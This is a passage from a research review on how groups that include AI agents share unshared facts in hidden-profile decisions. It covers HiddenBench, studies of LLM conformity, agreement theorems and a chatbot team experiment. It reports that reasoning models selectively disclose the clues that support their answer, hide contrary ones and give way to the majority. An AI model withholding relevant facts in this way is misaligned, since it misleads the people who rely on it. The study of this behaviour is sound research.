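| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
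|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Software discloses every fact at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models were nearly always right when every fact was in the open. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to agents not reliably sharing what they knew or asking what was missing. In the transcripts, the best models asked for more information, while weaker ones agreed on East Town without discussing it further. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, would remark that another agent's point about the dam was new to it and then ask for more.

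The scores for ordinary discussion in this experiment are strangely low. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% across all of the four-member tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% across the whole benchmark. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or something else about the procedure differed. The size of the improvement is therefore hard to trust, but the diagnosis rests on the high scores the groups reached with forced disclosure.

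This result also contrasts sharply with Faulmüller and colleagues' estimate that initial preferences would make almost half of human groups fail even after all the facts were shared. These models also had initial preferences, nearly always wrong ones, but readily gave them up once the facts were shared. For a group of models, then, the main difficulty is getting the facts shared, whereas in a mixed group the people would still have to be persuaded.

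Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then dropped to 13.3% after twenty. Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion improved the score by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six doing better than groups of five. Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

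### Newer models

The fifteen models in that comparison are mostly from 2025. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on two newer open models as part of a wider project on whether AI agents take account of what other people believe. Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 71.5%, slightly above the best model Li and colleagues tested. When Ruan and colleagues also told the agents to consider what the others might know and think, the scores rose to 75.3% and 79.2%.

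That is a large change in a short time, especially since neither model is among the strongest of 2026. The average of 30.1% therefore no longer describes what groups of models can do. The two teams ran the benchmark separately, so small differences between their scores don't mean much, but a gap of around forty points is hard to attribute to differences in procedure. About three in ten sessions still failed without the extra instruction.

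*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) covers newer models still, though it tests teamwork in general and not hidden profiles. It scores models on how they handle conflict, take initiative, take over tasks from others and resist unsafe pressure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. Frontier models rarely gave in to unsafe pressure. But in some failed runs, the model never named the problem in front of it, such as a teammate who quietly needed help. In others, it named the problem and then went along with what the teammate was pushing for. A fact would stay completely hidden only in the first kind of failure, because in the second the model raises it before giving way.

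### Agreement as a reason for leaving facts out

Developers train chat models to be agreeable, and many people suspect that this is why they leave awkward facts unmentioned. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that idea on nine models. They gave some agents in each team enough evidence to solve a hidden-profile task alone. In every round, each agent posted a recommendation and at most one of its private clues. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its answer, assuring it that nobody else would see the reply. They counted an agent as withholding if its private answer differed from the majority's but it publicly recommended the majority's choice.

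They combine this with a simple mathematical model of when a correct minority can win. Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong. An agent with the right answer goes along with the majority with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer privately as well with probability a, and the team has lost one of its few correct members. With probability 1 − c the agent speaks up instead, and visible disagreement makes agents reconsider. Let γ (gamma) be the net rate at which such reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones. The correct minority grows if

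(1 − c) × γ > c × a,

which is the same as saying that c must be below a critical value:

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a).

Mansuri and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5 as an illustration, which gives a critical value of about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the left side of the inequality is 0.42 and the right side is 0.15, so the truth spreads. If they withhold 80% of the time, the two sides are 0.12 and 0.40, so the truth dies out.

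Consistent with this, teams in the experiments gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded each team's critical value. Agents withheld more when instructed to value cohesion and less when instructed to answer honestly. When the researchers forced agents to go along with the majority every time, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished.

Forcing agents to always say what they thought, however, helped only one of the four models in that follow-up, the old GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, already gave the same answer in private as in public, so they had no disagreement left to reveal. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching off reasoning in the same model made discussion more useful. Mansuri and colleagues caution that a private answer is only a measurement,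 not proof of what a model believes. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that recent models are too easily persuaded than that they are simply being polite.

The finding that matters more for an AI on a committee is that reasoning models tended to disclose the clues that supported their current answer and keep contrary clues private. This habit is especially harmful in a hidden profile. In the judges' example, a partly informed AI with this habit would repeat the shared facts and leave out the four that only it has, because they all count against its recommendation. Stasser and Titus suspected their students of doing the same in 1985, though an AI could do it without having a reputation to protect.

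### Agreement comes quickly

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared agreement among models with agreement among people on the same problem. Shao started from records of 100 human groups discussing the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each person, Shao created an agent that began with that person's answer, then let the agents discuss the puzzle. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat and reasoning modes.

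About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. In the 45 groups where every person spoke, the people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. The corresponding agents reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this restricted comparison after seeing the results, but matching people and agents based on the answers people had submitted gave almost the same gap.

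Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. In chat mode, hiding the agents' messages from one another reduced full agreement from 87% to 31%, and agreement on a wrong answer from 32% to under 5%, so conversation was causing many of the shared errors. In reasoning mode, 84% of groups agreed on the right answer when the task used familiar letters and numbers. When Shao replaced these with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the groups still agreed nearly every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

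Everyone in this puzzle sees the same cards, so no agent had an unshared fact to leave out, but the speed of agreement is still relevant. The reasoning-mode groups reached a common answer in 2.3 rounds on average, and the chat-mode groups in 4.4. In human groups, early votes keep unshared facts from coming up, and there is no obvious reason this would be different for models that can post only a clue or two per round. The agents may agree this quickly only when there is a right answer to find. In a small trial with five groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, Shao's agents stuck to their opinions more than the people did.

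### When the user has already made up their mind

A human committee usually tells its assistant, more or less openly, what it wants to do. Ruan and colleagues have the closest evidence on how assistants respond, though it concerns users with mistaken beliefs rather than users with a favourite option. They examined records of real programming sessions with AI agents and judged that about 47% of users' instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agent recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly it followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

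In one of their examples, a user sees an error about a missing software package and asks the agent to install it again. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it would follow the user's request but wouldn't fix the error. In another, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture, while GPT-5 explained that the paste doesn't belong in the pot.

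In both cases, the request assumes something mistaken and leaves out the useful fact. The committee puts its AI in the same position when it asks for the case for B. But a package is either installed or not, whereas B might look defensible to a model that has only part of the evidence. Models are probably less likely to object to a preference than to an error, but Ruan and colleagues' experiments don't test that.

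They do show that models often have the relevant understanding and fail to use it. Ruan and colleagues asked six models to help simulated users whose requests rested on a false belief. They told each model either just to help, or to state what the user probably believed and knew and then base its help on that. The second instruction raised the quality of GPT-5.6-Sol's help by 13 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over four subjects. Telling the model to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, improved its help much less.

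### Are these only prompting failures?

One could reasonably reply that the models were following their instructions. Nobody told the agents in HiddenBench that their facts differed or told the programming agents to look for mistakes in the request. On this view, the AI has no problem with unshared facts, and adding a sentence or two to its instructions would fix the behavior.

Instructions clearly help. On the three original HiddenBench tasks, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 36.7% by telling the agents that their information differed, and to 46.7% by telling them to share everything. A prompt about the other agents' knowledge raised the scores of the two newer models that Ruan and colleagues tested by nearly eight points each. Li and colleagues also got large improvements from an elicitation protocol, a short fixed procedure for exchanging facts.

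But even when told to "share everything", GPT-4.1 fell well short of the 73.3% it reached with the full profile. Li and colleagues take this to mean that disclosure is not enough unless agents can also tell which facts are critical. Their experiment with forced disclosure suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents didn't share everything when told to. Similarly, Choi and colleagues' teammate was long-winded despite instructions to be brief. Mansuri and colleagues' honesty instruction reduced withholding, but the reasoning models stayed above their critical values under every instruction, because an agent that has already adopted the majority's view has no dissent to report.

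The reply is also stronger for designers than for users. A company that builds a meeting assistant can write the instruction once and test it. Committee members would first have to suspect that the AI knows something they don't, and groups with a hidden profile usually don't suspect this, since everything they have heard points the same way. Bean and colleagues' participants could have typed in every symptom and asked what else the doctor would want to know, but few people do that without help.

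Volunteering private facts is also harder when there are many of them. An agent in the evacuation task has only one and can easily state it. An assistant that has read four hundred pages of a committee's documents can't usefully repeat them all, so it has to work out which facts the others lack and which might matter to them, often before it knows what they know. The newer models' higher scores on HiddenBench suggest that they are getting better at this, but the benchmark gives each agent so few facts that it hardly tests how well it chooses among them.

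## Does a recommendation carry the facts behind it?

An AI that doesn't mention the facts only it has will usually still say which option it prefers. Because that preference depends on everything the AI has read, a committee can benefit from those facts without hearing them, but only if its members know what evidence lies behind the preference and how much of it they have already counted. The same condition applies when people go round the table and rely on one another's views in this way.

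### Adding up views and adding up facts

The problem is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. Log-odds are zero when the two probabilities are equal, and the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up.

Suppose A is the best option, but the evidence everyone shares lowers the natural log-odds that A is best by 3. Four members, one of them an AI, each hold one unshared, independent fact that raises the log-odds by 1. If A started at even odds, each member alone would put the log-odds at −3 + 1 = −2, which is a 12% chance that A is best.

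| What the group does | Calculation | Log-odds for A | Probability that A is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the four views | (−2 − 2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Adds the four views | −2 − 2 − 2 − 2 | −8 | 0.03% |
| Pools the facts | −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | +1 | 73% |
| Adds the views and subtracts the repeats | −8 + 9 | +1 | 73% |

Averaging the members' views leaves the group where each member began. Adding them makes the group almost certain of the wrong answer, because the sum includes the shared −3 four times. Removing the three extra copies, which total −9, gives +1. In general, a group of n members has to subtract n − 1 copies of the shared evidence from the sum of its views.

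So views can be enough for listeners who know which evidence was shared. Suppose the members take turns giving a probability. The first says 12%. The second knows that the shared evidence alone gives log-odds of −3, works out that the first speaker must hold something worth +1, adds another +1 and says 27%. The third and fourth reason the same way and say 50% and 73%. The group has then reached the right answer without anyone stating a fact.

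Members of a hidden-profile group seldom know which of their facts are shared. A colleague's score of −2 might combine the −3 from the shared facts with one good point, or it might rest on entirely separate evidence, in which case a member would be correct to add it to their own score. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of radiologists who all read the same X-ray and whose combined opinions are worth no more than one in the worst case.

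People combine views fairly well when each person's evidence is separate. Meyen and colleagues showed each member of a trio a different rapid series of red and blue discs, then asked the trio whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Because the members saw different evidence, they didn't have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The seven trios were about as accurate as a formula that adds the members' log-odds, though they weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula does.

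Listeners learn less from a bare recommendation than from a probability. In the example, a member will say "not A" whether their unshared fact is worth +1, +2 or −5, so the others learn very little about that fact. Everyone still feels more confident, because all four members say "not A".

A fully informed AI would put A at +1, while the three people would each put it at −2. Averaging the four views gives −1.25, and adding them gives −5, so the group would still reject A. The people should adopt the AI's figure outright because it already includes everything they know, but they would have to know that it does.

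### What honest agreement guarantees

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem about people who exchange conclusions but not evidence. Two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different private information. If their new estimates for some claim are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people reach common knowledge when they tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

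To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's estimate is 70%. We can sort all the situations that common knowledge leaves open into groups, where the first person cannot tell apart the situations within a group. The claim has a 70% chance of being true within each group, so it has a 70% chance overall. If it were also common knowledge that the second person's estimate was 60%, the same reasoning would give 60% overall, which contradicts the first result.

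Reaching the agreement the theorem describes can take more than averaging two estimates. Aumann imagines two people estimating the probability that a coin's next toss will be heads, with every possible bias of the coin equally likely at the start. If each has seen one toss, one heads and the other tails, they estimate 2/3 and 1/3, and after hearing each other's estimates they both settle on 1/2. But someone who has seen three heads in four tosses also estimates 2/3. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses an estimate is based on can't tell how much weight to give it, so the two may have to keep talking.

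*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) analyzes what happens when two people take turns stating how probable they think an event is. After each statement, the listener rules out every situation in which the speaker would have said something else, then replies with a new estimate. If there are finitely many possible situations, the two must eventually agree.

People who exchange probability estimates may be learning from each other even when their estimates don't change. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two perfectly rational people each say 25%, each say 25% again, and then both say 75%. Each "25%" is informative because it rules out some situations in which the speaker would have been certain.

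The four-member group can behave in the same way. If the members write down their estimates at the same time, all four write 12%. Members who know which facts are shared can then work out the other three facts and revise their estimates to 73%. A committee that stops as soon as everyone agrees would settle on 12%.

### Agreeing while the decisive facts stay unstated

Two people may reach the end of a conversation and still miss the answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example with two random bits, which can be pictured as the threads on two machine parts. Each thread is metric or imperial with equal probability, and the parts fit only if the threads match. An engineer knows the thread of one part, and an AI has read the file on the other. Asked whether the parts fit, each honestly says 50%. They already agree, and repeating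 their estimates would change nothing, but they would know the answer for certain if each told the other which thread their part has.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis observed that such cases are rare. For almost any starting probabilities, one exchange of estimates gives the same result as sharing the evidence. In the machine parts example, if the AI's part had a 51% chance of being metric, an engineer with a metric part would say 51% and one with an imperial part would say 49%. The AI could then identify the engineer's part from the number and work out the answer.

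That argument depends on people stating exact numbers and listeners working out the facts behind them. An engineer who says "about fifty-fifty" reveals none of those facts. In ordinary meetings, where people round their estimates or only name a favourite, groups probably miss the answer much more often than the mathematics suggests.

Frongillo and colleagues give a condition under which agreement does guarantee accuracy, in the sense that the agreed estimate is close to the one the pooled facts would give. The two people's information must have diminishing returns, so that learning what Alice knows doesn't improve the estimate more for someone who already knows what Bob knows than for someone who doesn't. This must hold however much the conversation has already narrowed down what each of them might know. The machine parts example violates the condition as badly as possible, because each fact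 is worthless alone but decisive with the other.

They measure disagreement as a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates. If that is at most ε, then each person's average squared error is at most

10 × ε^(1/3).

Guaranteeing a typical error of no more than ten percentage points requires ε to be one in a billion, which means the two estimates typically differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a worst-case bound, and most pairs would do better. When the information only nearly satisfies the condition, the possible error grows by the size of the shortfall.

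In a hidden profile, the returns from learning more facts are closer to increasing. In the log-odds example, a group has no reason to prefer A until it learns a fourth unshared fact, which changes its decision. The formal condition concerns averages over everything the members might have known, so one example can't show that it fails. But Li and colleagues' evacuation task is like the machine parts, because members can see that a low bridge is dangerous only when somebody else mentions the dam.

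### A doctor and a model

Aumann assumes perfectly rational people, an assumption that fits committees and language models poorly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a much weaker requirement. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns giving estimates until they nearly agree.

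The requirement is a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the cases they give a 70% chance turn out to be true, and likewise for other percentages. Collina and colleagues also require this within each set of cases in which the other party's last estimate was the same. For example, if a doctor estimates 70% whenever the model's last estimate was 40%, about 70% of those cases should turn out to be true. Collina and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, the two parties' estimates come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1 ÷ (ε²δ) rounds. The final estimate is also more accurate than either party's first one, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

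The doctor and the model need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within ten percentage points in nine cases out of ten. If they exchange only recommended treatments, the bound falls to 1 ÷ (εδ), where ε now measures how much worse one treatment looks than the other. Software can adjust almost any model to meet the requirement on its side, but nobody can adjust the doctor that way. A doctor who sees many similar patients and learns their outcomes might come close to meeting the requirement, but a committee that makes one appointment a year has no such record to learn from.

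Two parties can predict more accurately together than either does alone and still not use all the facts they hold. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can match the best joint rule of the kind under study by exchanging only predictions, provided a "weak learning condition" holds. The condition is that whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's information also beats it, at least slightly. The machine parts example does not meet this condition either.

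They also prove that two ideal reasoners who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear rule on their combined information, whatever the starting probabilities. A linear rule gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Such a rule can solve the problem of the three judges if the judges estimate how far A is ahead. So in principle, two ideal judges who held all the facts between them could solve it by trading estimates until they truly agreed. Human groups usually stop long before that, once they find they share a favourite.

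Parties who stop once they agree on an action can miss a much better one. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which both parties agree immediately on what to do, although k bits of well-chosen information would have led them to the best decision. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, the agreed action can earn as little as 2^(−k/2), which is about 0.03 when k = 10. They also show that wherever the weak learning condition holds, and trading predictions therefore works, a short message of bounded length with the right information is enough to come close to the best decision.

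### Models that exchange moves, probabilities or everything

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compare recommendations with probabilities directly in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. In one of their puzzles, Alice holds the first and third pieces of evidence and Bob holds the second. Suppose the first favours one action by 20 percentage points, and the other two favour the opposite action by 15 and 10, which together outweigh the first. Alice recommends the action that her first piece favours. Bob infers her 20 points, weighs his 15 against them, and still leans her way, so he repeats her recommendation. Alice can't tell which action her third piece favours until she knows Bob's piece, so she repeats the recommendation too. The pair ends up with the worse action in a quarter of all cases. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, each message adds one piece of evidence, and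 after three messages they reach the answer that all three pieces support together.

Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of language models a six-by-six maze, with half of the squares hidden from each model. They used GPT-5 and three smaller models. For three of the four, stating probabilities worked no better than recommending a move, and for GPT-4.1-mini it helped only a little. The stated probabilities did not match how often the models were right. When software corrected the probabilities using a pattern learned from 100 other mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

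Some of that improvement had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any suggestion other than down or right did about as well as the full correction. GPT-5 gained slightly more from the full correction than from this rule.

In another version, each model received the other's entire response, including its reasoning, and the two models tested this way solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze itself. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose groups of models were nearly always right once software had disclosed every fact. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues' models received a few short sentences of fact, while these received a long argument about a half-visible maze. If an AI pastes its reasoning into a committee's chat, the members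 may therefore be unable to use the facts it contains.

### People who have already chosen

All of these theorems assume that the parties revise their estimates properly, but Aumann doubted that people do. He mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit their existing ideas. Experiments on hidden profiles have since found that listeners do this even when they receive the facts themselves.

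In experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, most people who had first chosen a candidate from misleading facts still chose wrongly after reading all the facts. Participants also rated how important and accurate each fact was, and how far it counted for or against the candidate. They rated the facts that supported their first choice as better evidence, and this bias statistically accounted for their tendency to stick to it.

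In their second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the transcript with plain lists of facts about the candidates. Some people read one list, chose a candidate, and then received the other two lists. Others received all three lists at once, without making an early choice.

| How people received the facts | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% |
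| All three lists at once | 78% |
| One complete list with no repeated facts | 87% |
| Three-person groups, one list per member, then discussion | 7% (1 of 15 groups) |

The individual conditions had only 15 to 18 people each, but the gap between 25% and 78% is too large to be due to chance. People in both conditions read identical material, so the early choice caused the difference. The shared facts appeared on all three lists, and people who had not yet chosen handled the repetition fairly well. That is more encouraging than Fiedler and colleagues' finding that listeners count repetitions even after a warning. Repeats may be easier to discount in written lists than in a recording.

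These figures also help to interpret Faulmüller and colleagues' estimate that almost half of groups would fail even with a perfect exchange of facts. If each of three members has a 25% chance of finding the answer, there is a 0.75³, or 42%, chance that none of them will. An estimate of about that size depends on one correct member being enough to convince the others. If groups went with their majority instead, only about 16% would succeed.

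The format of the facts also matters. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people solved a hidden profile more often when they listed and sorted the facts while reading a discussion than when they only read it. An AI could easily do that sorting for a committee. But in Faulmüller and colleagues' own experiment, people had tidy lists, and most of those who had already chosen an option still failed to solve the profile.

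People also make worse decisions when they know what others in their group prefer. In three of the four experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), some participants first received invented information about their fellow members' preferences. They were less likely to solve the hidden profile than participants who received none, and their reduced attention to the facts explained the difference. The British Psychological Society reports that real groups showed the same pattern when they began by exchanging preferences. Mojzisch told the society that 90% of group discussions start that way.

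In a later experiment by Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and a colleague, majority members were more biased than minority members towards unshared facts that supported their own preference, and they solved the hidden profile less often. Making it clearer that the task had a correct answer reduced this bias only among people who did not know what the others preferred.

An AI that opens with its recommendation could therefore do harm even if it lists all its facts afterwards, especially if it has only some of the facts and those favour the wrong option. Early dissent from a fully informed AI might prompt a closer look at the evidence, but it would also put all the people in the majority, and people in the majority judge unshared facts least fairly. None of these experiments involved an AI, so they don't show which effect would be stronger. They are still a good reason to put the facts before the recommendation,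 as several procedures for eliciting unshared facts do.

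## Do teams use a fact that only the AI holds?

A fact that only an AI holds is easy to discount, because nobody else can confirm it and it often counts against the option people like. Zercher and colleagues tested this most directly, using 81 teams of German-speaking students. Teams with a fully informed AI did much better than teams without an AI, but teams with a partly informed AI, which held facts that nobody else had, did no better than teams without one.

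Zercher and colleagues attribute the second result to distrust of the AI, but their figures suggest another reason. Members of those teams had enough facts between them to find the best option without the AI, and most teams failed to put those facts together.

### Choosing a pilot

Each team played an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a job as a long-haul pilot. Every candidate had ten attributes, such as concentrating well over long periods or being a know-all. Gamma, the best candidate, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while Alpha, Beta and Delta each had four good and six bad. Zercher and colleagues gave every member the same 16 shared facts, which covered all of Gamma's bad attributes, one of its good ones, and every good attribute of the three rivals. They divided the 24 unshared facts into three equal portions and gave each member one.

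| Facts counted | Gamma | Each of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts and one portion | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Shared facts and two portions | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| Shared facts and all three portions | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Participants had ten minutes to memorise their facts and then privately named a favourite. The researchers told them that each person had some facts the others lacked and that one candidate was the best. The teams then talked face to face for up to half an hour, with a small bonus for a correct choice.

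Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran GPT-3.5 on a laptop and had all forty facts. The last 28 had two people and Alex, which had only the facts that the third person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team and said that it had relevant information, but not how much. Alex greeted the team, offered to help, and then replied to what people typed. The experiment therefore tests what people do with an AI's facts, not whether an AI offers them unprompted.

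| | Three people, no AI | Three people, fully informed AI | Two people, partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28.0% (7 of 25) | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 28.6% (8 of 28) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Bias towards mentioning shared facts (50% means none) | 59.7% | 50.9% | 59.9% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |
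| Teams whose choice matched the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

Technical problems cost the researchers eleven videos, so the figures on which facts people mentioned come from 70 of the discussions.

### Why the fully informed AI helped

A team guessing at random would choose Gamma a quarter of the time, so the teams without an AI did hardly better than chance. The fully informed AI more than doubled that success rate without giving teams any new information, since at least one member had read each of its forty facts ten minutes earlier. This shows that an AI can pool what team members know if someone has already given it all of that information, which is useful to a committee whose papers are all on file. The result doesn't show whether people will accept a fact that none of their colleagues has seen.

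Alex probably helped partly by making up for what participants forgot. Before the discussion, participants recalled only about two and a half of the six attributes they had read for each candidate. Alex could list them all, which may be why teams with an AI mentioned many more shared facts as well as more unshared ones. A printed sheet with the forty facts might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this. Sharika and colleagues' groups, who could keep notes, chose correctly about half the time without an AI.

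Zercher and colleagues counted a fact as mentioned whenever somebody said it aloud, and the person at the laptop often read Alex's answers to the others. The rise from 39% to 79% in the share of facts mentioned therefore doesn't mean that people shared twice as many of their own facts.

Alex gave its recommendation and its facts in the same chat, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds. Twenty-two of the 28 teams got the complete list of facts from the fully informed Alex, and 18 of them chose Gamma. Only one of the other six teams did. The recommendation alone thus seems to have persuaded few teams, as one would expect, since it conveys much less than the facts behind it. But the teams decided what to ask, and those that asked for everything may have been more careful in other ways too.

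### A recommendation that deserved rejection

On the facts given to the partly informed Alex, Alpha, Beta and Delta tied for first place and Gamma, the correct choice, came last. Zercher and colleagues had adjusted Alex's instructions until it would name a specific candidate, so it had to recommend one of the three wrong ones. It was sensible for a pair to reject this advice, and every pair that chose Gamma had to do so.

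The gap between 79% and 41% in the table is therefore poor evidence of distrust. When the AI was fully informed, following its advice meant choosing correctly, so the 79% largely repeats the accuracy figure. When the AI was partly informed, 20 of the 28 pairs chose one of the three rivals. If Alex had picked one of those rivals at random, its pick would have matched the pair's choice in about 24% of teams, but the two matched in 41%. Perhaps the pairs gave the advice some weight, or Alex and the students both tended to choose Beta, who was the most popular favourite before the discussion.

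### Enough facts, badly combined

Teams didn't need the facts that only Alex held to identify Gamma as the right candidate, although Zercher and colleagues describe those facts as necessary for completing the task properly. Under their scoring rule, any two of the three portions put Gamma ahead, as the table of portions shows. Two people who pooled everything they had read could therefore have found the right candidate without Alex. One person could also have done it by adding their own unshared facts to Alex's.

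The pairs did not ignore what Alex told them. They discussed the facts that only Alex held about three times as much as those that only one of the people held, and nearly twice as much as those that only the other held. Only the larger difference was statistically clear, and some of the discussion was people reading aloud from the screen. The pairs also got Alex to repeat its information more often than teams with a fully informed AI did, 2.2 times compared with 1.4.

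A rough calculation suggests that the discussions brought out enough facts to show that Gamma was the best choice. It assumes that good and bad facts were equally likely to be mentioned, within both the shared and the unshared facts. Given the percentages in the table, the average pair then heard 4.3 good and 2.6 bad facts about Gamma, and 3.4 good and 3.5 bad facts about each rival. Anyone who kept a tally would have chosen Gamma. The same holds for teams without an AI, which heard 2.9 good and 1.7 bad facts about Gamma, and 2.3 good and 2.3 bad facts about each rival. The assumption may well be too optimistic, since people prefer to mention facts that support their favourite. But if it is roughly right, getting facts mentioned was not the main obstacle in either kind of team.

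People may not have been tallying attributes. Alex was instructed to count every attribute equally, but teams most often used it to discuss how much particular attributes matter in a pilot. A team that cares strongly about Gamma's reluctance to attend training could choose somebody else without having overlooked any information. The pairs could also have typed in the facts they remembered and asked Alex to count again, which would have made a partly informed AI almost fully informed, but they seldom did.

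The best predictor of success was whether any member favoured Gamma from the start. All eight pairs that chose Gamma with the partly informed AI included such a person. The test statistics that Zercher and colleagues report imply that 11 of the 28 pairs did, so the AI did not lead any of the other 17 to the right answer. In the teams without an AI, 6 of the 11 with a Gamma supporter chose Gamma, as did 1 of the 14 without one. With the fully informed AI, success had no significant relationship with the members' initial preferences.

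The comparison that makes this arm of the experiment look like a failure is a little unfair to the AI. The fully informed Alex joined a complete team, while the partly informed one replaced a person. An old chatbot given one person's facts did about as well as that person would have done. Pairs may also have had an advantage unrelated to AI, because a lone supporter of Gamma has to persuade one person in a pair and two in a trio. With only 25 to 28 teams in each arm, the true success rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't show that teams make less use of an AI's unshared facts than of a colleague's.

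### Facts that nobody can confirm

Zercher and colleagues attribute the pairs' poor results to a lack of social validation. Nobody else could confirm the facts that only Alex had, so people treated them as possible errors. They questioned Alex more closely, trusted it less, and went back to the candidates they had liked at the start.

Several observations fit this account. People trusted the partly informed AI less than the fully informed one and questioned its answers more often (0.90 times per person, against 0.35). In the videos, people seemed more surprised by an unshared fact when it came from Alex than when it came from each other. Despite the researchers' introduction, participants thought of Alex much more as a tool (4.2 on a five-point scale) than as a team member (2.4). Zercher and colleagues suggest that this perception made agreement from another human matter more than agreement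 from the AI.

Average trust was 3.47 in one arm and 3.21 in the other, both a little above the middle of the scale. The University of Mannheim's April 2026 summary of the research, *AI as a Team Member*, therefore overstates the result when it says that trust arose only when members could understand and verify what the AI contributed.

It is also unclear whether low trust caused the poor decisions. Participants rated their trust after the discussion, when Alex had already recommended a candidate without a very good reason. That bad advice might have lowered both their trust in Alex and their interest in its facts. Team size may also explain some of the trust gap, because Zercher and colleagues compared trust in teams of different sizes. Hedrih (2024), in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, describes Dutch research in which people in two-member teams trusted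 human teammates more than AI ones, while people in three-member teams trusted the two similarly.

Zercher and colleagues say that their work is exploratory. They developed their account of trust from the data, and they turned some of their research questions into hypotheses while revising the paper. Their diagrams linking trust to accuracy are proposals for later experiments to test.

Telling people what information the AI has might have helped. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) cites older research in which human teams reliably matched an expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. Zercher and colleagues' participants did not know what information Alex had. A sentence such as "Alex has eight facts that neither of you has seen" would have been easy to add and might have changed how the pairs treated those facts.

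Some suspicion of Alex was reasonable in any case, because people reading a screen can't tell an invented fact from one that only the AI holds. When a human colleague is the only source, the others can ask how that person knows. An AI would be easier to check if it showed the reference letter or test report that the fact came from, since people wouldn't need a second member to vouch for it. Zercher and colleagues advise managers to encourage checking against original documents, but their chatbot had none to show.

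### How to test the explanation

An experiment on this question needs a task in which the people's own facts, even when fully pooled, favour a wrong option. Otherwise, a correct decision doesn't show that the team used the AI's fact. The pilot task doesn't meet this condition.

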